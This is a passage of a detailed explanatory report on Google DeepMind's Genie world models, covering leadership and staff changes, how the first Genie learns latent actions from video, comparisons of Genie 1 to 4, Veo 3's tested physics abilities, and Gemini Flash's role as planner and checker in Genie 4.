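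Google may have wanted that knowledge of geometry to help reduce object drift in Genie, or it may simply have wanted a team with relevant experience and a leader the lab already knew. The Genie 4 page does not mention Cube or meshes, so for now the acquisition is better evidence of recruitment than of a change in method.

### The August 2026 change at the top

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive and become the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the move as formalising his shift away from daily management and towards AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Hassabis told staff that he believed AGI was close and that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

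Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. He is a senior vice president rather than chief executive, reports to Pichai, and remains Google's chief AI architect. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, he oversees Gemini model development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers. Genie presumably comes under frontier research, but neither Nolan nor Hürriyet Daily News mentions it.

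Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years and had founded its deep-learning team. Pichai credited him with leading work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and on the Deep Q-Network, an agent that learned to play Atari games. The Deep Q-Network learned the value of each move directly, without predicting what the screen would show next, so it was not a world model in this report's sense. That work is more than a decade old, though, and is weak evidence of how he sees Genie now.

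Jeff Dean's departure became public at the same time. Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years at the company to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals joined him. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply cloud computing, so his exit was friendlier than a move to a rival lab.

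Google was under pressure when it made these changes. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind a June launch target. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5 percent on the news.

The reshuffle matters for world models mainly because it affected two people who had argued for them. Hassabis made the lab's firmest claims that AGI must understand the physical world. He had also been close to the simulation work, welcoming Brooks in person, advising on Genie 2 and giving guidance on the two models after it. He still advises DeepMind's teams on models and research but no longer runs them day to day. Vinyals, who called world models a way for AI to understand the world, has left.

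It is too early to tell whether Kavukcuoglu will treat the work differently. Genie 4 came out twelve weeks after he took charge, so the Genie group must have done most of the work on it under the old arrangement, and its release is weak evidence of the new management's priorities. However, he had been among those giving guidance since Genie 3, so he already knew something about the project when he took over.

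### Who left, and for where?

Brooks, whom DeepMind hired specifically for the world-simulation program, is its clearest loss. Two other prominent departures relate to world models more broadly.

Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that Silver, who co-wrote the MuZero paper, had left to found his own AI lab, Ineffable Intelligence. The lab lost his experience with learned planning, but he is not credited on Genie 2, 3 or 4, and there is no sign that his departure slowed them. Vinyals's move to Discovery Loop matters more for the effort to give Gemini an understanding of the world than for Genie. Shazeer, Jumper and Dean were greater losses to Google as a whole, but none of them is credited on Genie either.

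Seven of the 23 key contributors to Genie 3 are not on the Genie 4 core list, but they have not necessarily left the company. One of them, Agrim Gupta, is listed further down the same page among the members of partner teams. The other six may have changed projects, left the company or fallen outside a new rule about whom to credit. The same caution applies to Rocktäschel, Singh and Bolton.

Figures for the whole lab suggest that keeping researchers has become harder. In the second quarter of 2023, just after the merger with Brain, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, according to data from Zeki, which tracks the movement of AI talent, published by Fortune (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Of those who left in the preceding year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

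With two hires for every exit, DeepMind was still growing, and any large organisation would find it hard to sustain a ratio of 12 to 1. But Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1 and OpenAI's was 5.7 to 1, so DeepMind's was lower than those of the two rivals it was most visibly losing people to. Zeki's figures do not separate world-model researchers from the rest. The Genie credits, at least, have gained far more names than they have lost since August 2025.

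## How do the Genie models work, and what can they do?

DeepMind published less about how Genie works as more people worked on it. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis et al., 2024) describes the first model in full, including its size, parts, training data and the chips used. DeepMind kept the trained model and dataset private, but the paper includes instructions for building a small version that runs on a single mid-range chip. The Genie 2 announcement has only a short passage on design, and the announcements of Genie 3 and Genie 4 mostly cover what the models can do. The first Genie is therefore the best guide to how such a model works, although DeepMind has not said how much of its design the later models use.

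### Learning the controls from video

To learn p(s′ | s, a), a world model needs data that records which action *a* came before each new state. The robot with the sticking door has a record of when it shoved the door and when it reached for the key. Ordinary video shows a character jumping but not which button the player pressed. Most earlier world models needed recordings with the actions attached, which are scarce, while plain video is abundant on the internet. Bruce and colleagues designed Genie to infer the missing actions.

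To train the first Genie model, Google DeepMind researchers searched public videos for keywords related to two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a scene viewed from the side. The search produced 55 million 16-second clips, which filtering cut to 6.8 million, or about 30,000 hours. The clips ran at 10 frames per second and measured 160 by 90 pixels, about the size of a thumbnail. They had no text descriptions and no record of which buttons the players pressed.

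Genie consists of three neural networks. The *video tokenizer*, with 200 million parameters, compresses each frame by replacing every patch of four by four pixels with a token, a whole number that points to one of 1,024 entries in a learned codebook. A frame becomes about 920 tokens and shrinks from 43 kilobytes to a little over one kilobyte. A decoder turns the tokens back into a frame.

The tokenizer also uses earlier frames when it encodes a new one. In a comparison of small models, this design scored 81.4 on Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much generated video differs statistically from real video (lower is better). A tokenizer that encoded each frame separately scored 114.5.

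The *latent action model*, which has 300 million parameters, supplies the missing *a*. During training, an encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, then passes a single code to a decoder. The decoder must predict the next frame from that code and the earlier frames. There are only eight possible codes, so each carries three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. Training therefore favours codes that give the decoder the most useful information it can't infer from the earlier frames.

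Suppose a character stands still in one frame and is slightly further right in the next. The decoder can copy the hills and platforms from the earlier frames, but those frames don't show which way the character will go, so the most useful information for the code to carry is "moved right". Code 5 comes to mean "right" without anyone labeling it, because that meaning helps with prediction across millions of clips.

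A weakness of the method is that its training objective rewards any code that explains the change between frames, whether or not the player caused it. If the camera or an enemy accounted for more of the change, a code could represent its movement instead of the player's action. Platform games suit the method because the player's character usually causes the main change on the screen.

The *dynamics model* predicts what happens next. It has 10.1 billion parameters, nearly all of the model's 11 billion. It estimates

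p(z_{t+1} | z_1, …, z_t, a_1, …, a_t),

where z stands for a frame's tokens and a for a latent action. During training, Bruce and colleagues hid between half and all of the tokens in the frames and scored the model on how well it filled them in. They used 256 of Google's TPU v5p chips and 942 billion tokens.

All three networks are transformers, in which the calculation for each token draws on other tokens. If every token in a clip drew on every other, a clip twice as long would take about four times the computation. Genie reduces this by alternating between two kinds of layer. In one, a token draws only on tokens in the same frame, and in the other, only on tokens at the same position in earlier frames. Most of the computation then grows in proportion to the clip's length.

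### From key press to new frame

Suppose a player gives Genie a sketch of a knight on a ledge and presses button 3.

1. The tokenizer turns the sketch into about 920 tokens.
2. The program looks up entry 3 in the table of eight latent actions and finds a list of 32 numbers.
3. The dynamics model combines the tokens with those numbers and produces the next frame's tokens in 25 passes.
4. The decoder turns the new tokens into a picture, in which the knight has started to jump.
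5. The new tokens join the history, and the player presses another button.

After training, Bruce and colleagues keep only the latent action model's table of eight actions and discard the rest, because the player now chooses the actions.

The player doesn't know in advance what each button does, and Bruce and colleagues compare finding out to learning the buttons on a new controller. Each button had the same effect from one starting picture to another, even when the picture was a child's drawing or a photograph unlike anything in the training clips.

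Genie produced about one frame per second, so one second of play, which has ten frames, took about ten seconds to generate. It could use only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play. If a character passed a tree, walked on for two seconds and then turned back, the model had no record of the tree. The demonstrations on the project's website were sharper than the model's own frames because the team trained a larger decoder to produce them at 360p (360 lines of pixels).

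### Do the latent actions mean anything?

Bruce and colleagues tested whether the buttons affect the picture by replacing the right latent actions with random ones. They used PSNR, a measure in decibels that rises as two pictures become more alike, and calculated

Δ_t PSNR = PSNR(x_t, x̂_t) − PSNR(x_t, x̂′_t).

Here x_t is the real frame, x̂_t is the frame Genie predicts using actions inferred from the real clip, and x̂′_t is its prediction using random actions. If the actions had no effect, the difference would be zero. After four steps, a version of Genie with 2.5 billion parameters scored 1.91, meaning random actions raised the squared pixel error by roughly 55 percent. When the latent action model received tokens instead of raw pixels, the score fell to 1.33. Compression seems to have removed some detail about movement.

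That test shows only that the buttons have an effect. A better test of what they mean used CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never seen. The team used the latent action model to label every step in videos of expert play. They trained a policy to predict those labels, then used a small set of recordings with the real button presses to translate each latent action into a CoinRun action. With as few as 200 such samples, the policy solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions throughout.

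This is good evidence because the translation did not depend on what was on the screen, so it could work only if each latent action meant roughly the same thing in every situation. However, CoinRun is a simple game from the same genre as the training clips. A separate model trained on videos of robot arms, with the recorded actions removed, suggests that the method also works outside games. It learned latent actions for up, down and left, and reproduced how a bag of crisps changes shape when a gripper handles it.

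### What changed in Genie 2, Genie 3 and Genie 4?

Genie 2, which Parker-Holder and colleagues announced in December 2024, moved from flat platform games to three-dimensional scenes. It starts from one picture and takes keyboard and mouse input, such as W to walk forward and the space bar to jump.

Genie 2 also draws frames differently. It is a latent diffusion model, which starts from random noise in a compressed version of the frame and removes the noise step by step. Each frame still depends on the earlier frames and the current action. To make the controls more reliable, the team used classifier-free guidance, which usually means predicting the frame with and without the action and then exaggerating the difference.

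The Genie 2 announcement does not explain how the model learned what the W key does. The team may have used some recordings with real key presses, or it may have translated latent actions into keys, as in the CoinRun test. The announcement describes the training data only as a large video dataset, so it is unclear whether Genie 2 learned its controls from unlabelled video, which was the first model's main achievement. The announcement also omits the model's size.

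The published clips came from the slow, full-quality version. The team made the lower-quality, real-time version by distillation, which means training a faster model to imitate the original. The lab also published some failures, including a ghost that appeared in a garden when the player had pressed nothing.

With Genie 3, users no longer had to choose between speed and quality. Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported 720p resolution at 24 frames per second, compared with 360p for Genie 2, according to Engadget. The model's later product page gave a range of 20 to 24 frames per second. Users could also type events into a running world, but an agent inside it could do little besides move around. For example, an agent could walk up to a door, but a user might have to type that the door opens. The announcement gives little detail about the design beyond the fact that the model generates each frame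 from the earlier ones.

Genie 4, announced on 27 October 2026, added sound and help from Gemini. It generates footsteps, crowd noise and speech, and characters can talk to the user. Users can also type more kinds of changes while a world is running, including camera moves. DeepMind says the model handles collisions, flowing water and human movement more realistically.

Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) gives Genie 4's resolution as 720p, the same as Genie 3's. The Genie 4 page doesn't give the frame rate, model size, training data or architecture.

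### Why speed and memory conflict

A conventional video game stores its objects in a list. If a robot leaves a key in room A and goes next door, keeping the key in the list takes almost no computing resources. Genie 3 has no list of objects and no stored map, so to draw room A correctly when the robot returns, it has to use information from the frames in which the room last appeared.

At 24 frames per second, the model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. It can't prepare the next frame far in advance, because that frame depends on a key the player hasn't pressed yet. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe this as the central difficulty. The history grows with every frame, and the model has to take it into account many times a second.

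The first Genie's design gives a rough idea of how much computation a one-minute memory would take, although Genie 3 may work differently. One minute at 24 frames per second is 1,440 frames, 90 times the first model's 16-frame memory. For each new frame of 920 tokens, a layer that works within the frame compares about 850,000 pairs of tokens, however long the memory is. A layer that looks back in time compares about 15,000 pairs with a 16-frame memory and 1.3 million with a 1,440-frame memory, so it goes from making far fewer comparisons than the other layer to making more. If every new token were compared with every token from the past minute, there would be about 1.2 billion pairs. A 720p frame also has 64 times as many pixels as a frame in the first Genie.

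A developer can save time by keeping less history, but then the model loses track of places. For example, when Willison (2024) played Oasis, a 2024 imitation of *Minecraft*, the model lost the place where he had been standing and generated a new world whenever he looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground. A few seconds of blank sky had probably pushed every frame that showed the landscape out of the model's history.

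The other ways to save time also have drawbacks. A smaller model, or fewer passes per frame, makes the picture worse, as happened with the real-time version of Genie 2. At Genie 3's speed, the first Genie's 25 passes per frame would come to 600 passes a second. Using more chips for each player costs money, and DeepMind has not disclosed how many Genie 3 needs. Storing an explicit 3D scene would reduce the computation needed for memory but, according to the Genie team, would make the worlds less dynamic.

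Small errors can build up even when a model has a long memory. An interactive model has already shown the earlier frames to the player and must continue from them, mistakes included, whereas a video generator that produces a whole clip at once can adjust the beginning to fit the end. DeepMind says Genie 3's consistency is "emergent", meaning it arose from training without anyone programming it. That is impressive, but it makes it hard to predict when the consistency will fail.

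### The four models compared

Whitwam (2025), in *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations*, put Genie 2's memory at about ten seconds. The table uses that figure because the Genie 2 announcement states that the model can redraw things that have left the view, but not how long it can remember them.

| | Genie (February 2024) | Genie 2 (December 2024) | Genie 3 (August 2025) | Genie 4 (October 2026) |
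|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 × 90 | 360p | 720p | 720p |
| Frame rate | About 1 per second | Real time only at lower quality | 20–24 per second | Real time, no figure given |
| Length of interaction | Not given | Up to 1 minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | "A few minutes"; 3-minute cap for subscribers | "Around a minute"; press reports say up to 2 |
| Memory | 16 frames (1.6 seconds of play) | About 10 seconds | Up to 1 minute | Not given |
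| Inputs | Picture, eight latent actions | Picture, keyboard and mouse | Text or picture, navigation keys, typed events | Text or picture, keyboard and mouse, live text prompts |
| Sound | No | No | No | Ambient sound and speech |
| Access | None | None | Selected academics and creators, then US subscribers from January 2026 | Selected testers, then subscribers and developers from November 2026 |

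### How long does a Genie world last?

The figures for how long Genie 3 stays consistent seem to contradict each other. In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that it did so for "a few minutes". In October 2026, Gangwar reported that Genie 4 could keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, "double Genie 3's limit", which would put Genie 3's limit at one minute.

Most of the confusion comes from treating different quantities as one:

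- *Visual memory* is how far back the model can refer when it draws a new frame. For Genie 3 this is up to one minute.
- *Length of consistency* is how long a world holds together before it visibly goes wrong. For Genie 3 the lab claims several minutes.
- *The session cap* is the point at which the service stops. In Project Genie this was 60 seconds for Genie 3 until November 2026.

A world can stay consistent for longer than the model's one-minute memory. If the robot walks around room A for three minutes and keeps passing the key, each new view keeps the key in memory. But if it spends 90 seconds in room B without looking back, the last frame that showed the key is no longer in memory. When the robot returns, the key may be missing or look different, even though the video stayed coherent throughout.

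"Double Genie 3's limit" most likely refers to the session cap. A summary in gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) says the maximum duration increased from one minute to roughly two. Gangwar's wording suggests a comparison of consistency, but the 60-second cap was still in force when he wrote. Genie 3's visual memory also lasts one minute, so the phrase could refer to that instead.

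Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers on 18 November, as Rivas and Kumar announced in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026). The same update let people explore a Genie 3 world for three minutes instead of 60 seconds, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) also reports three-minute sessions. This supports the lab's original claim of several minutes, since the 60-second limit evidently did not reflect what Genie 3 could do. But Google upgraded Genie 3 in the same update, so the longer sessions may be partly due to a better model. Subscribers also could not check the original claim for almost ten months after Project Genie opened.

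Genie 4's page says the model supports "around a minute" of continuous interaction, while Gangwar reported two minutes. The lower figure is the safer guide to what users can expect, with Gangwar's as an upper limit. Either way, Genie 4 seems to offer shorter sessions than the older model. Better pictures, sound and live editing may leave less computing power for a long history, but Google has not explained the difference.

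Genie 2 had a similar gap between its maximum and normal performance. The lab said the model could stay consistent for up to a minute, but Engadget reported that problems often appeared much earlier. BGR's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, Claims It Can Create Video Game Worlds* put Genie 2's usable interaction time at under 20 seconds, which matches the length of most clips the lab published.

### What still goes wrong?

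DeepMind lists many of the same limitations for Genie 3 and Genie 4. Neither model can accurately simulate several independent agents interacting in a shared world, and neither reproduces real places exactly. Both often generate legible text only when the words appear in the description of the world, so shop signs are likely to be garbled unless the user specifies their wording. DeepMind describes this last limitation in nearly the same words for both models, which suggests little progress on it in almost fifteen months.

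Genie 4's list of limitations has two new entries. The first is that visual details and object permanence (the continued existence of things while they are out of view) "can shift or drift over time". Drift becomes more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complicated text edits, and when the user moves around a scene, which are the uses that set Genie 4 apart from a video generator. The second is the accuracy of the audio, which the lab calls an area of continuing research. The lab no longer lists Genie 3's limited range of actions, but it does not state on the Genie 4 page how many actions an agent can now perform.

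The published prompts suggest further problems. The one for a scene with two axolotls asks for "exactly two axolotls, no more" and ends with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!" The prompt for an illustrated city forbids readable text and "visual glitches". People seldom write such instructions unless earlier attempts have gone wrong. According to the page, the recordings were shortened and the results are illustrative, so the demonstrations can't show how often a session succeeds.

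Outsiders have had little time with Genie 4. Google's announcement calls it the company's "most realistic and interactive" world model, as quoted in a Japanese news report, らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026). Gangwar's launch report describes the model's abilities largely in Google's words and repeats Google's warning about visual inconsistencies in longer sessions.

A small group of academics and creators got access to Genie 3 in August 2025, and US subscribers followed in January 2026. *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds from a photo* describes The Verge's test of the Project Genie app around its launch. At first the app readily produced imitations of Nintendo's *Super Mario* and *The Legend of Zelda*, but by the end of the test it was refusing some of those prompts, citing "interests of third-party content providers". The test shows that Genie 3 can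 reproduce the look of well-known games from a short request, and that Google can change what the tool will generate from one day to the next, which can make experiments harder to repeat.

Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford research group that studies the trustworthiness of digital records, gave Genie 3 a 1930s photograph of migrant workers. A tester walked into the scene towards a shack, then turned around. The photograph didn't show what was behind the camera, so Genie 3 invented a dusty landscape with period detail convincing enough to look like more documentation of the same place.

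Neither test counted errors or compared a generated world with a real one, so their results are impressions of quality rather than measurements. Starling Lab's result does show that the model fills in missing information with something plausible and gives the user no sign of where the photograph ends. All video and audio from Project Genie carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies AI-generated material, but the watermark does not distinguish the parts of a scene that match the source from the parts the model invented. Since November 2026, users have also been able to start a Genie 3 world from a 360-degree panorama, which gives the model the view behind the camera, but the model still has to invent anything hidden from that viewpoint.

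## How do Veo and Gemini fit into world simulation?

A generated world is of limited use to an agent if its objects behave wrongly. Two of DeepMind's other model families could help. Veo generates video and may have learned a good deal of physics from its training footage, and Gemini can reason in words about what should happen next. DeepMind says that Genie 4 uses Gemini models, but it has been much vaguer about what any Genie model takes from Veo.

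### What can a model learn by watching?

A video generator is trained to produce footage that resembles real footage. Learning regularities, such as that dropped things fall and wood floats, helps it do this for scenes it has never seen. It can learn these from video without acting, just as a child can learn that ice is slippery by watching other people fall.

Watching is less reliable as a guide to what an action will cause. From footage of doors, a model learns how often a door opens when someone on film shoves it, but the robot from earlier sections needs a prediction of what will happen if the robot itself shoves. The two can differ because people on film have reasons for shoving some doors and not others. If they shove doors they know to be loose and use a key for the others, nearly every shove in the footage will succeed. The model will then overestimate how often a shove opens the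 robot's door, which is only 70 percent of the time.

The model can learn to account for a door's looseness if it is visible in the footage. But if people handle the door differently because of what they learned about it the day before, the footage doesn't show their reason, and more footage of the same kind won't help. The robot can find out whether the door is loose by pushing it.

For an agent to act in a video model's output, the model must take an action input at every step, which the first Genie got by inferring latent actions. The model must also generate frames in order, quickly, and with some memory of earlier frames. Veo 3 was not built for this. PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) notes that Veo 3 can produce 4K video, far sharper than Genie 3's, but that its clips last under ten seconds and users can control only the output.

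Training an agent by trial and reward also requires judging whether the agent succeeded. Genie 3 is not given a goal, so a person, a program or another model has to watch and decide. In Genie 4, a Gemini model does something similar.

### What does Genie take from Veo?

In Google DeepMind's Genie 3 announcement, Parker-Holder and Fruchter count Veo among the lab's advances in world simulation, but they do not say that Genie 3 reuses Veo's trained network, data or design. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* goes further and says that Genie 3 incorporates techniques from Veo 3, including its "deep understanding of intuitive physics".

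The difference matters because whatever Veo has learned about physics, such as how objects fall, is spread across the numbers in its trained network, so engineers can't copy it into another model the way they can copy a technique. Genie 3 could have gained that knowledge by starting from Veo's network or by training on Veo's output. If its developers reused only Veo's methods, Genie 3 had to learn physics from video itself.

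The published credits add very little. On the Genie 4 page, Hadsell and colleagues thank Nick Matarese, a partner-team member who co-wrote the main study of Veo's abilities, but one shared name could have many explanations. Genie 4 could plausibly have inherited something from Veo, but DeepMind has not documented it.

### What Veo 3 could do without extra training

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study Matarese worked on, is the best evidence of what there was to inherit. All nine researchers worked at Google DeepMind. They tested whether Veo could solve visual problems it had not been trained to solve. They gave it an image as the first frame and a written instruction, and it returned an eight-second clip.

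The researchers generated 18,384 clips. Of these, 744 came from 62 exploratory tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and the researchers judged the results themselves. The other 17,640 came from seven tasks with larger test sets and numerical scores, most of which compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

Veo 3 did much better than Veo 2 on several of the seven tasks. In one, the model had to slide a red circle through a five-by-five maze to a green circle without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78 percent of these mazes within ten attempts, and Veo 2 solved 14 percent. In a counting task, the model had to line up between one and nine animals against a white background. Veo 3 got the number right in up to 93 percent of cases within ten attempts, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance.

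Allowing ten attempts inflates these scores. Someone guessing a number from one to nine would be right at least once in ten tries about 69 percent of the time, which makes 93 percent less impressive. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that solved 14 percent on a single try would solve 78 percent in ten. Veo 3's single-try rate may be well above 14 percent. That rate matters for world simulation because an agent inside a simulated world sees only one version of what happens next.

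The remaining results were mixed:

- *Finding edges.* Veo 3 scored 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised model. Some of its "errors" were real details, such as foliage, that the human annotators had not traced.
- *Separating objects.* The shapes it marked overlapped with the correct ones by 0.74 on average, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana (0.73). Asking for a green background instead of a white one raised the score from 0.66 to 0.74, possibly because green screens are common in video.
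- *Editing pictures.* Three human raters judged the edits. Veo 3 preserved details and textures well, but Veo tends to add camera movement or animate people when nobody has asked for it.
- *Mirroring a pattern.* Veo 3 clearly beat both Veo 2 and Nano Banana. The wording of the instruction mattered enormously, with a gap of 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts on random patterns.
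- *Visual analogies.* Veo 3 could copy a change of colour or size from one object to another. On reflections and rotations, both models did worse than chance, and taking a majority vote over more attempts made their answers worse still.

Veo's own contribution is hard to isolate because a language model in Google's service rewrites each instruction before it reaches Veo. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved some tasks itself, including the Sudoku puzzles. To check, they gave three of the key tasks (mazes, symmetry and robot navigation) to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and it could not reliably solve them from the picture. So Veo itself contributed to solving those tasks. Google was already pairing a language model with a video generator a year before Genie 4.

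### How good is its physics?

None of the seven larger tests measured physics. Wiedemer and colleagues left it out because other researchers had recently built benchmarks for it, so their evidence on physics comes from the exploratory tasks. These are some of the results:

| What Veo 3 had to show | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| A mirrored sphere rolling through a room, with correct reflections | 12 |
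| A person laying a vase on its side | 12 |
| A glass sphere rolling through a room, with the view through it upside down | 11 |
| A rock released in water | 10 |
| A silk scarf draped over a vase | 8 |
| A bottle cap released in water | 7 |
| Objects falling on Earth | 6 |
| Objects falling on the Moon | 6 |
| A Bunsen burner heating a material | 3 |

Veo 3 seems better at rendering how things look than how they move or change. It was nearly perfect on optics but got falling objects right in only six of 12 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate on falling objects could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 79 percent. Most of the tasks also used a single starting picture, so even a perfect score shows only that Veo 3 can handle that picture.

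The paper also reports outright failures. A glass fell to the floor without breaking and then tipped upright on its own. Two colliding objects paused on contact, and then an invisible force pushed them together. When a person tried to put a golf ball into a narrow-necked vase, the ball went through the neck even though it was too big to fit.

One of Veo 3's failures bears directly on world simulation. The researchers drew arrows on a picture of several balls and told the model to move each ball in the direction of its arrow, but it could not do so consistently. An arrow is a crude form of action input, and a model that can't follow one isn't ready to simulate a world for an agent to act in, even if it renders reflections well. Genie's training is meant to close this gap.

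Physics-IQ, a benchmark from January 2025, is a stricter test. Three of its five authors, Kevin Swersky, Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos, also worked on the Veo study. It gives a model the opening of a filmed experiment and compares the model's continuation with what really happened. Physics-IQ found that the video models of the time had severely limited physical understanding, and that this understanding was unrelated to how realistic their clips looked. The results don't cover Veo 3, which came later. They are still a reason for caution about treating the photorealistic demonstrations that the lab has used to promote Genie 4 as evidence that it understands physics.

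More recent work gives little reason to drop the warning. Wu, Yang and colleagues reviewed the field in *Visual Generation in the New Era* (June 2026) and added their own stress tests, including cases on fluids, buoyancy and irreversible changes. They conclude that current systems excel at appearance but still struggle to understand causes and keep track of a scene's state. They also argue that common evaluations overestimate progress because they reward visual quality. Much of their discussion concerns image generators, so it applies to Genie only indirectly. The Genie 4 page has no physics score for a direct comparison.

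Wiedemer and colleagues are more optimistic. They regard their scores as a lower bound, since a better prompt or starting picture might reveal abilities that theirs missed, and they expect video models to become general tools for vision as language models did for text. The improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 is evidence for that, but it is less clear whether the improvement extends to physics, because the comparisons between the two models included no physics tasks.

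### What is Gemini Omni?

By October 2026, DeepMind was crediting a different model, Gemini Omni, with Genie's realism. Hadsell and colleagues write that Omni "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior". Deutscher (2026), in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*, describes Omni as a video generator that Google introduced in May. The Genie 4 page does not mention Veo.

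Omni had not replaced Veo as a product by then. Around the time of the announcement by Hadsell and colleagues, DeepMind's website listed Omni in the Gemini family, with the slogan "Create anything from anything", and Veo separately among the specialised models, next to Genie. Omni may have been developed from Veo or shared data with it, but the lab's published descriptions of Genie 4 don't establish either.

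They also don't explain what "anchors" means. Genie 4 might have started from Omni's trained network, which would be the most direct way to inherit its knowledge. It might instead have been trained to imitate Omni's clips. Or Omni could run alongside Genie during play and correct its images, though this seems least likely because a second video generator would add computation and delay to every frame. Gangwar writes that Genie 4 "builds on" Omni, which is consistent with all three possibilities.

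### A storm reaches the harbour

The role of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap reasoning model, is clearer. Deutscher writes that it keeps a simulation's frames consistent with one another. Gangwar calls it a guiding agent that plans events and checks on them, which is closer to what Hadsell and colleagues describe. To see how the parts fit together, suppose a user is walking along the pier of a calm harbour in Genie 4 and types "a storm reaches the harbour".

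Flash breaks the request into steps: clouds gather out at sea, the wind picks up, waves start to rock the boats, rain sweeps over the pier, and people run for shelter. Flash then passes the first step to Genie, presumably as a text caption like those in the lab's robotics demonstration.

Genie generates the next frames. Leiphone's *拉爆游戏引擎？*, a Chinese analysis that appeared two days after the launch, describes Genie as combining three things: the frames so far, the user's controls, and the written instruction currently in force. In the notation used earlier, that is

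p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t, a_t, c_t),

where x is a frame, a is a key press or mouse movement, and c is the instruction. Flash changes only c. The user still controls a, and can turn to look at the boats while the clouds build up.

Flash meanwhile checks the frames. If the sky has darkened but the water is still flat, the step about waves has failed, and Flash can reword it and try again. If the user types "the lighthouse goes out", Flash fits the new event into its plan. The Genie 4 team, quoted by Deutscher, says that Gemini checks whether each step succeeded and "adapts its plan in the moment".

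Flash can correct only what comes next. For example, it can prompt for bigger waves. If a fishing boat disappears while the user is looking at the lighthouse, Flash can prompt for another boat but can't guarantee that it will be the same one.

Leiphone points out that the two models also have to work at different speeds, because Genie must keep producing frames while Flash is processing. At Genie 3's rate of 24 frames per second, a judgement that took one second would arrive 24 frames late. An instruction to swing a boat against the pier could reach Genie after the boat had left the harbour. Leiphone suggests fixes such as timestamping each instruction to match the frame it was based on, and discarding it if the scene has since changed. DeepMind has not published how Genie 4 handles this delay, or how the written instructions enter the network.

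### When the checker also wrote the script

A more serious problem is that Flash judges events it requested. Suppose Flash instructs Genie to show the wind snapping a boat's mooring rope. Genie generates the scene, Flash detects that the rope has snapped, and the step counts as a success. This shows that Genie followed the instruction, but nothing in the loop tests whether wind of that strength would break that rope. Leiphone compares the danger to a Chinese idiom about an official who pointed at a deer and called it a horse.

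A conventional physics engine avoids this problem because it calculates the forces before drawing the result. It can still use the wrong value for the rope's strength, but asking for a different outcome doesn't change the calculation.

In the Veo study, Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium. The person got the walnut out with a tool in 11 of 12 clips, but the tool avoided passing through the glass in only one. A checker that tested only whether the walnut was out would have approved 11 clips, ten of them physically impossible. Flash might detect such errors because it processes the intermediate frames as well as the last one, but DeepMind has published no figures on how often it does.

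Some outcomes aren't visible. The Genie 4 page shows a robot arm dispensing liquid into a laboratory plate. Leiphone notes that the arm can come down, pause and rise convincingly even if no liquid has reached the right well. A careful checker would sometimes have to record a step as unconfirmed and look for more evidence.

This matters much more for training agents than for entertainment. A user who asks for a storm wants to see one and won't mind if a rope snaps too easily. But an agent that ties up boats in Genie should find that a good knot holds and a bad one slips. If Genie generates whatever outcome the instruction describes, both knots work equally well and the agent can't learn which is better.

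Leiphone sensibly proposes starting twice from the same scene, changing one action, and seeing whether the outcomes differ as they should. Genie 2's restarts from a single frame showed that this is feasible. The checker should also be independent of the model. In a board game, for example, a simple program could decide whether each move was legal, but that would not be enough if the program had to read the positions of the pieces from Genie's own faulty pictures.

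### Would a hybrid design work better?

Genie 4 is already a hybrid in a loose sense, because one part of the system plans in words and another generates pictures. A stronger hybrid would also keep an explicit record of the world, and Genie would draw each scene from that record as well as from earlier frames. For the harbour, the record might list each boat, its position, whether it is tied up, and what has happened to it.

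Such a record would serve the same purpose in Genie's memory as the object list in a conventional game. Leiphone suggests keeping short-term details, such as a person's posture, in recent frames, and completed events and unmet goals in a compact log. Flash seems a natural place to keep this log, since it already follows the plan.

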